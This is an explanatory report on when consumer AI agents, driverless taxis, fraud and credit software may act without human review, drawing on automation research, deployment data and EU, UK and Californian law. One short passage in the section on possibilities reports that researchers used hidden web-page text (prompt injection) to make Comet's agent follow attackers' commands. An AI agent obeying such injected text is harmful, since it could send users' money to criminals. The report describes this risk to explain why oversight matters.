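# When Consumer-Facing AI Should Act Without Human Review

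## What it means for an AI to act without review

Consumer-facing AI is software that advises members of the public or acts for them, for example by recommending products, answering complaints, making bookings or paying bills. Much of it now consists of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can carry out tasks with many steps by operating other software, such as a web browser or a payment service. The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which stresses a model's control over its own processes and tools. Under either definition, the software can act without prior human review, and the companies that offer it have to agree with their customers on how much unreviewed action to allow.

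Suppose a household's AI agent has access to a supermarket account, a bank card, the family calendar and a clinic login. In one week it reorders the groceries, books a flight to a cousin's wedding and renews the father's blood pressure prescription. Which of these may it do without review? A wrong grocery order costs little, and the family can return most of it. The flight costs several hundred dollars and is non-refundable. The main risk of renewing the prescription is to the father's health, because the drug or dose may no longer suit him, and he may be no better able than the agent to judge that.

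### Four arrangements

An AI decision is unreviewed if it takes effect before any person has checked it. The flight booking takes effect at payment. The family can usually edit the grocery order until the shop packs it, so looking at the basket the evening before still counts as a check. The checker does not have to belong to the household. If the agent requests a prescription renewal and a doctor reads the request before approving it, a person has reviewed the decision, even though the father never saw it. A standing rule, meaning a permission set in advance for a whole kind of action, does not count as a check. "Reorder milk when it runs low" authorises the milk order, but the order is still unreviewed because nobody looks at it.

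The household can set up any of the tasks in four ways:

- The AI advises. It lists three flights, and the mother books one herself.
- The AI acts after approval. It fills in the passenger details and waits for her to confirm the payment. Engineers call this a human in the loop.
- The AI acts while a person can intervene. It places the grocery order, sends a notice, and anyone in the family can change or cancel it before the van leaves. This is a human on the loop.
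- The AI acts, and review comes only afterwards, when somebody goes through the month's receipts.

A human on the loop and a review of the receipts both allow unreviewed decisions, but they differ in how much a person can still prevent or correct. That depends on the task as well as the design. If the agent notifies the mother just after buying a non-refundable ticket, she can no longer intervene, so for the flight a human on the loop amounts to review afterwards, unless the agent delays the payment and she happens to see her phone in time. Reviewing the groceries late at least improves next week's order, but a late check of the prescription may reveal a wrong dose that the father has already taken for a fortnight.

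Advice and approval formally leave the decision with a person, but the person may not really decide anything because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong suggestion. For example, an agent proposes a flight on the 14th, and a mother confirms it even though the calendar on the fridge shows an exam that day. In an error of omission, the machine gives no warning of a problem, and the person, expecting one, does not look for the problem. For example, the agent might not flag that a new medicine interacts with an old one, and nobody reads the leaflet. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers make these errors, but the concept shows how a person can approve an action without checking it.

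Users may also be unsure which arrangement they are in. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that an AI will do what one wants in a situation where it could fail. Reliance is letting its output or action stand, whatever one believes about it. The distinction comes from research on industrial and cockpit automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, explains it using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. A worker may trust a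 machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

Suppose the agent has booked twenty flights for the mother without a mistake. She trusts it highly and would say so in a survey, but she still wants to confirm the wedding flight herself. She would lose the money if anything were wrong, her sister mentioned on the phone that the date might move, and she would have to explain a bad booking to the family. The father thinks the agent is mediocre at groceries but lets every order through, because checking forty items takes longer than dealing with a wrong one. People's willingness to let an agent act without review therefore doesn't prove how much they trust it.

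The goal is appropriate reliance, which in Lee and See's account requires trust to match what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. They cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill workers rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability "calibration", a word that AI researchers more often use for the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. They add that trust should be specific, so a family that relies on the agent for groceries would not automatically trust it as much with prescriptions, and would reassess it after a software update.

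Lee and See also identify three bases for trust: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Most households can judge an agent only by its performance, because they see the orders that arrive but rarely know how the agent chooses between two brands or whether the shop pays for the choice.

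A single visible mistake can also weaken trust built on performance. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often chose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, although evidence-based algorithms predict more accurately. People were most reluctant to use the algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. If the same holds in the household, people would restrict an AI agent more after one botched booking than they would a travel agent.

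*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the opposite finding. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. By then, belief in a general aversion to algorithms had spread well beyond psychology, and Logg and colleagues note that companies selling algorithmic advice often took great pains to present it as purely human. Both results can be true, because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly in people who had seen the algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to a piece of advice. Taking advice is also the mildest of the four arrangements, and someone who gladly follows a fare recommendation has not agreed to let the software buy the ticket.

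*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 paper, reports three studies relevant to people's wish for the last word. Participants made forecasts for money and could use either their own or those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference persisted when the experimenters severely restricted the changes participants could make. However, a forecasting task in which people keep some control is different from letting an agent spend their money.

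### Levels of automation

The four arrangements are a coarse version of an older idea, which is to grade automation by how much it leaves to people. Sheridan and Verplank devised the first such scale, which had ten levels, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that designers can automate each of a system's functions to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In the flight booking, the agent can search every airline, compare the results with the calendar and pick a seat on its own, while the payment waits for a person. Deciding whether to automate the booking therefore means making a separate decision for each function. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply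 replacing them.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what automation does to the person left in charge, mainly in process plants but with examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the worker an arbitrary remainder, which is to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs are harder than they look. People cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without practice, so the worker who must take over in an emergency has become a beginner when the plant needs an expert. The most fundamental problem, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task", is that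 the worker must judge whether the computer is deciding well, when the company installed it because it decides better than the worker.

This applies only partly to the household. A chemical process can fail within seconds, but a booking can wait an hour for an answer, so people rarely have to take over in a hurry. They also don't have to watch a grocery agent continuously for half an hour. But her observation that people stop monitoring effectively once a system has run acceptably for a long time still applies. After fifty good orders, the family has little reason to read the next one. And if the agent compared four hundred fares, the mother can check whether its choice seems acceptable, but not whether it was the best one.

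In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rebuilt the scale for AI agents around the role of the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", so it is the developer's choice and separate from the agent's capability. To show this, they take one agent through all five levels with the same tools and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

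| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and drives the work | Control everything |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and works in parallel with the user | Edit the plan, take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause, request changes |
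| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Supply a password, approve or reject |
| 5. Observer | Does everything | Read the activity logs, use an emergency off-switch |

At level 1, "operator" means the user; otherwise it means the company or public body that offers the AI to consumers. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scale and attaches stricter controls to the higher levels.

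The levels do not map exactly onto the four arrangements. An approver is a human in the loop for the payment, but the hundred smaller choices before it go unreviewed. The scale also has no place for a checker other than the user, such as the doctor who reads the prescription request. Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and agency is more useful for the household. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, and an agent with fewer tools has less of it. An agent that can reach only a supermarket account with a spending cap can run unsupervised for months and do little damage, so restricting an agent's access can sometimes substitute for reviewing its actions.

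### Whose threshold counts

A trust threshold is the point at which someone will let an AI act without review in a given kind of case. The user, the operator and the regulator each have one. Any of them can usually insist on a check, so the strictest threshold determines whether the AI acts alone. In the household, the strictest party may differ from task to task. A regulator is unlikely to care about the yoghurt and the operator is glad of the order, so the family decides. For the flight, the mother might be happy to skip the confirmation while the operator insists on it because it has paid for too many disputed tickets. For the prescription, the patient and the operator may both be willing to let the AI act alone, but the law may still reserve the decision for a licensed professional.

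The thresholds differ partly because the same error rate affects each party differently. Suppose the agent gets one booking in ten thousand wrong. A family that flies four times a year will probably never experience the error. An operator with ten million bookings a year will see it a thousand times, leading to refunds and perhaps newspaper stories. A regulator has to consider the people whom the error would harm most. Thresholds also depend on more than measured performance. Bainbridge listed the public's refusal to accept high-risk systems "with no human component" as a reason automated plants would keep their human staff, separate from efficiency.

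When several parties set thresholds for human review, the strictest one usually applies. A more accurate agent or a more trusting customer therefore changes nothing if another party's threshold is stricter. A strict threshold may not hold, however, if the party that set it can't enforce it. A family that wants to confirm every order can do so only if the app has a setting for it, and otherwise has to stop using the app. A regulator can enforce a limit only to the extent that it can see what the software does.

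Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" to make an outside limit visible. A developer would submit its agent to a third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The third party would run its own tests and issue a certificate stating the agent's maximum level in that environment. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply. A single maximum level for the whole agent fits the household awkwardly, since the family needs three different answers from the same software. Level 4 comes closest, because the user can name in advance the actions that require approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how the agent should recognise a consequential action that nobody thought to name.

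## Which consumer decisions AI already makes alone

Older and more specialised software already makes some consumer decisions without human review. Banks have long let software block card payments without asking an employee first, and driverless taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Most deployments of agents built on language models do seem to keep a person involved, especially where an agent spends money, based on evidence from late 2025 and early 2026.

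The table sorts some common consumer uses of AI by when a person gets involved. It divides review after the fact into cases that a person looks at when a customer objects and cases that nobody ordinarily looks at.

| When a person comes in | Examples in 2026 | What makes errors tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Purchases through ChatGPT Agent | The user can refuse a wrong order |
| During the action, on request | Driverless taxis | A measured safety record |
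| On appeal | Declined card payments, refused instant loans, removed posts | Quick reversal, or another provider to turn to |
| Usually never | Approved card payments, spam filtering | Small losses, or a bank that refunds them |

### Counts of agents in use

Nobody has counted all consumer AI deployments, so the share that keep a person involved is unknown. The closest substitutes are a survey of deployed systems, a sample of individual actions and an index of products.

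*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent executes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Such low limits don't necessarily mean close supervision, because an agent could search for a flight, choose one and pay for it within five steps. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems and external customers, who can be other businesses, were the main users of 40%, so the survey doesn't mainly cover consumer products.

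Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and the interviews help explain why people stay involved. In 16 of the 20 cases, engineers had set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. Teams reported releasing agents to their own staff first, where mistakes did less harm and colleagues could catch them. Agents for outside users worked under tighter limits, including mandatory approval at critical steps. However, the researchers recruited partly through their professional networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the fieldwork ended in November 2025. They caution against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

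Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, from agents that customers had built on its Claude models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each contributed a few per cent at most. Because the sample counts individual calls, a coding session with hundreds of file edits weighs much more than one restaurant booking. Claude classified the calls and could not see any review that customers carried out later in their own systems.

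In Anthropic's sample, people had some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The overall average of 73% therefore overstates human involvement in the most complex tasks.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the best source on products, documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Three coding tools require confirmation before they edit files or run commands. Four browser agents require it only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that act autonomously have none. The researchers relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence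 with developers and did not test how the agents behave, so a documented confirmation step may fail in use.

Thirteen of the 30 agents are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, which may affect consumers without their knowledge. On HubSpot's platform, for example, an agent's actions require approval by default, but a business can let an agent respond to a trigger in the background without approval. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that people are told by default that they are dealing with an AI. A customer who gets an email from a business that uses one of these platforms often cannot tell whether an employee saw it first.

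The Index leaves out software that does only one kind of job, and the other two studies cover only agents built on language models, so all three miss the consumer decisions that software has handled alone for longest. The result also depends on whether one counts products or decisions. Most agent products may ask for approval at some point, but unreviewed decisions almost certainly outnumber reviewed ones, because software screens every card payment and every incoming email. None of the three studies covers the second half of 2026.

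### Card payments, loans and posts

Suppose the mother from the earlier example stops for petrol on the way to the wedding. While she stands at the pump, her bank's software estimates the risk of fraud and approves or declines the payment. No employee could review the payment in that time. If the software approves it, nobody at the bank looks at it unless she disputes the charge. If the software declines it, she will often get a message asking whether the payment was hers, and a reply can lift the block within a minute.

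When a bank's AI wrongly declines a card payment, the cardholder loses some time and may be embarrassed, and the merchant may lose a sale. When it misses a fraud, the bank or the merchant usually pays, since US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50 and many banks waive even that. Banks can automate this decision because customers can quickly reverse a wrong decline and usually don't pay for missed fraud. Automation works less well for a traveller abroad with one card and no phone signal. It also works badly if the bank freezes the whole account, because the customer may miss a rent payment while waiting for an employee to investigate.

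Instant credit works similarly, but the losses fall differently. Software combines the applicant's form with a credit record and returns an offer or a refusal within seconds, though lenders often send borderline applications to an underwriter. If the software is too generous, the lender loses money but can spread the loss over thousands of loans and set its interest rates accordingly. A wrongful refusal harms the applicant, and the lender rarely finds out because it never sees whether the person would have repaid. The applicant can try elsewhere, but that helps little if the next lender relies on the same faulty credit record. Mistakes on a store card with a limit of a few hundred dollars do limited harm to either side, while for a mortgage, lenders usually still involve an underwriter.

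Social media platforms receive too many posts for people to review them all before publication, so software removes some suspected spam, nudity and terrorist material by itself. The person who posted it can usually appeal. Restoring a holiday photograph two days later undoes most of the harm, but restoring an announcement of a demonstration is no use once the demonstration is over. Appeals also reveal only the mistakes that users contest, so a platform with few successful appeals may still be removing many harmless posts.

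### Driverless taxis

Driving is the field in which AI most visibly acts without a person's approval, even though a crash can't be undone and may kill someone. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to data from the state's regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

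Waymo employs people to help its cars remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), when the driving software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request for information to a remote worker, whose advice it can use or reject. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They do not monitor the cars continuously. This is a form of escalation, in which the AI passes a case to a person. It differs from having a human on the loop because nobody is watching when a car fails to detect that it needs help.

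For a long time, outsiders could not tell how much the cars depended on this help. In early 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that it had asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and that all seven refused to say. Hubbard has since used California's data to count 161,824 stops for remote assistance by Waymo cars in the third quarter of 2026, or about four per 100 rides and about one every 200 miles. Passengers would notice fewer, because nearly half of the miles had no rider aboard. If the stops are spread evenly over the miles driven, a passenger would experience one in roughly 50 rides of the average length, 4.25 miles.

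The remote worker can also introduce an error. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies had said their software would ignore dangerous advice. One incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that adding a person doesn't always make a decision safer. The companies also differ in how much they let remote staff do. Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, whereas most of the others said their workers only give guidance.

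The case for letting the cars drive without prior approval rests on their measured safety. By Waymo's analysis, which covers 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. According to Quartz (2026), the research behind these figures has been peer reviewed, but the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on country roads. They also cover the whole service, including remote staff, so they cannot show how safe the software would be if nobody answered its requests.

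The regulator's count supports this. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though it drove 18% more miles. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. Few other consumer uses of AI have a known number of errors, a known amount of use and a human benchmark.

JD Power (2024), a market research firm, found that 76% of people who had ridden in a driverless taxi were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of the general public without that experience. EVMagz reports a sample of 3,773 people, of whom 773 lived in cities with such a service. The gap probably overstates how much a ride raises confidence, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in one. Among non-riders in cities with driverless taxis, confidence was 34%, which suggests that seeing the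 cars every day raises confidence somewhat. This comparison is less prone to the same bias, since few people choose a city for its taxis.

Public opinion has moved more slowly than robotaxi service. JD Power (2026) found that 58% of American consumers could correctly identify full automation, up from 43% in 2024, but that confidence had not risen as quickly. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggests that the public may be warming to the idea. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents between February and May 2026 found that only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi and that most doubted its safety (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Britons were the most uneasy about driverless cars, at 73%, in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries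 feel about self-driving cars*.

Waymo needed only permission from regulators and enough willing passengers to fill its cars, so it did not have to persuade most of these people. In a county of millions, even 5% of residents is a large market. Pedestrians and other drivers share the road with the cars regardless of their opinion of them, so their safety depends on the safety threshold regulators set.

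### Shopping agents

In shopping, an AI can often do everything up to the payment. Whether it then stops for approval depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues documented at the end of 2025 that ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, proceeds by itself once it has a task, and the user cannot easily steer it until it finishes. If the mother asked ChatGPT Agent to book the wedding flight, she would have a chance to correct the date before checkout, but with Comet she might not discover the mistake until she read the confirmation email.

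A good returns policy can make an unreviewed purchase tolerable, but it would not help with the non-refundable flight. The card rules that protect the mother against a thief may not help her much either, because she gave the agent access to the card herself. Nobody has yet published data on agents' purchasing errors comparable to Waymo's crash data, so users can't easily judge how often they would need a refund.

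Retailers also set their own limits on what AI agents can do. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, the fashion group that owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own. When a shopper picks a Walmart item in Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket.

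This means the shop, like the user, the operator and the regulator, has its own threshold for letting the AI act alone. A shop may stop an outside agent for reasons that have little to do with errors, since letting the agent handle the whole purchase risks the shop's direct relationship with the customer. A stop at checkout is therefore weak evidence that the AI would have bought the wrong thing. PYMNTS also reports that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases in its research were completed on Amazon's own website. Because Amazon blocks outside agents, the AI in most of those cases probably helped with the search and left the buying to the shopper.

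In PYMNTS's *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026), most of the people surveyed were reluctant to give AI the final say on payments and irreversible decisions.

### What is possible and what companies offer

Anthropic argues that agents could already work more independently than they are allowed to, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". The evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth, but if capability had been the only limit, it would be expected to jump with each new model. The typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds.

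Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that its model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure is how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs, and it refers to tasks the model completes only half the time. A household would not let an agent book its flights if it failed that often, so this kind of estimate is a poor measure of what an agent could safely do without review.

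Builders tend to see reliability as the main problem. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, far more than named compliance or governance. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), also lists reliability and security concerns among the main obstacles to adopting agents.

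Security can justify a confirmation step even when an agent rarely makes mistakes by itself. In 2025 researchers showed that attackers could make Comet follow their commands by hiding text on a web page, a technique known as prompt injection. An agent that has booked a thousand flights correctly might still send money to a criminal the first time it reads a page written to deceive it, so users can't predict this risk from its past accuracy.

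In 2026, Anthropic introduced an automated check that can decide some of Claude's permission requests in place of the user, and Utah began a pilot that phases out doctors' review of prescription renewals. Support chatbots continued to answer customers without an employee reading the reply first. Users also loosen checks as they gain experience. Newer Claude Code users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something went wrong, though programmers watching their own code are better placed to do that than most consumers.

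Waymo introduced driverless rides in stages. In July 2026 it announced that its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would soon drive without a specialist behind the wheel, at first carrying only employees. By early September it was opening the service to the public in three of the four cities.

Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months, while its cars on city streets continued without anyone at the wheel. It resumed freeway driving at the end of July and restored access gradually. Hubbard estimates that Waymo's California rides in July and August were about 9% below the June level, and thinks the pause may explain the dip. Waymo went back to an earlier stage with a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. In July those cars were driving themselves with a specialist on board, although other models with the same generation of software were already carrying passengers without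 one.

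## Checking where the law requires a person

Before considering whether human review is worth its cost, an operator needs to know whether the law allows a decision without it, and who pays if the decision is wrong. The answers depend largely on whether the AI decides something about a customer or acts for one. Several laws give people a right to human involvement when software refuses them a loan or a medical treatment. Very few require a person to approve a grocery order, and if the order is wrong, the dispute is over who bears the loss.

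The laws on decisions about people also differ in when the person has to come in.

| Law | Consumer decisions covered | When a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Those with a legal or similarly significant effect | Before the decision, or afterwards on request if an exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | While the system is in use, from December 2027 |
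| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Those with a legal or similarly significant effect | Usually afterwards, on request |
| California privacy regulations | Lending, housing, education, jobs, healthcare | When a customer opts out or appeals, from January 2027 |
| California health insurance law | Denials on medical grounds | Before the denial |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and its Article 22 restricts automated decisions. Suppose the household lives in Europe, and the father applies online for a €6,000 car loan. Software refuses him within seconds. To find out whether that was lawful, the lender has to answer four questions:

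1. Did the decision rest solely on automated processing? It did, because nobody at the lender looked at the application.
2. Does it have a legal effect on him, or affect him in a similarly significant way? The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An agent's choice between two brands of milk would not qualify.
3. Does an exception apply? There are three: the decision is necessary for a contract with him, EU or national law authorises it, or he has explicitly consented.
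4. Are the safeguards in place? A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let him obtain human intervention, put his point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must itself contain suitable safeguards.

Even under an exception, an automated decision can use sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

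In the fourth step, a person intervenes only after the refusal, and only if the father asks. A lender can therefore comply with Article 22 and still make decisions that no person has reviewed.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted these conditions in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data behind the score and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

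If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU avoided this outcome in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by treating the score itself as the decision wherever it plays "a determining role" in granting credit. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was insufficient. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if no customer objects.

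The ruling affects any company that sells risk scores or recommendations, since the company may be making automated decisions even if it never deals with the consumer. It also means that a decision may still count as automated when an employee is involved, if the employee nearly always follows the score. The judges did not say how often a bank would have to depart from a score for the score to stop being decisive.

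### What makes human involvement meaningful

Article 22 would be easy to evade if any employee's click counted as involvement. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023 about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found no evidence that their role was much more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

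California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test into its regulations. A reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An operator can check most of this from training records, job descriptions and the layout of the reviewer's screen.

Neither test sets a minimum time per case. In 2023, the newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, the doctors had the training and authority to overrule the software but could not have read the files. A log of how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the outcome would expose this problem. A low rate of changes proves little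 by itself, because the software may be right.

### Pending changes to Article 22

Article 22 still has its original wording in December 2026, but the EU is negotiating an amendment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The practical dispute is about the word "necessary" in the contract exception. Under the current wording, the father could argue that automation was not necessary for his loan, since an underwriter could have decided it. Under the proposal, the lender could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision.

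The member states, which negotiate through the Council, have changed their position on the rewrite. Their first draft dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this and opposes any reopening of the article. The May draft restored the rewrite in a weaker form. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that this draft kept the existing "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and moved the clarification about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding. Barczentewicz favours the reform and regrets that the clarification was moved.

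The member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026) expects in February 2027 in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. A lender that plans its loan process around the proposed wording takes a risk, because the text may change again or fail to pass.

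### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of a system rather than individual decisions. Providers of high-risk AI must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

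These rules do not create a general duty for a person to approve each decision. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a human on the loop can be enough if that person can really intervene. A lender whose staff monitor the software and can halt it might satisfy Article 14 but still have to offer the father human intervention under Article 22.

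The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. It expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud, so the bank that blocks a card payment at the petrol pump has no duty under Article 14. AI shopping and travel agents are not on the list either.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Barczentewicz gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this part of the Omnibus took effect in July 2026. Article 22 still applies during the delay.

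Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform's software may remove a user's holiday photograph without human review. If the user complains, a platform above a certain size must have qualified staff supervise the decision, and software may not make it alone.

### Britain and California

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The EU prohibits significant automated decisions, with three exceptions. In Britain, a company may now make them on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restriction now applies mainly to sensitive data.

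The British reform also changed the definition of an automated decision. In *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, described a solely automated process under the previous wording as one that is "totally automated". The statute now defines it as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a standard European regulators had already reached by interpretation. A British lender therefore has more freedom to automate, but will find it harder to argue that a decision falls outside the rules because an employee clicked a button.

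California's regulations on automated decision-making technology apply to software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. It can therefore either send customers who opt out to staff from the start or review only the decisions that customers contest. If the reviewers in the ordinary process already meet the three-part test above, these regulations do not apply.

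### Health insurance denials

Some American states require a clinician's involvement before a health insurer's decision takes effect, but only for denials. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another competent licensed health professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers there may still use AI to sort and approve requests. Arizona requires a medical director to review medical-necessity denials personally and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse determinations even in part, and Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial.

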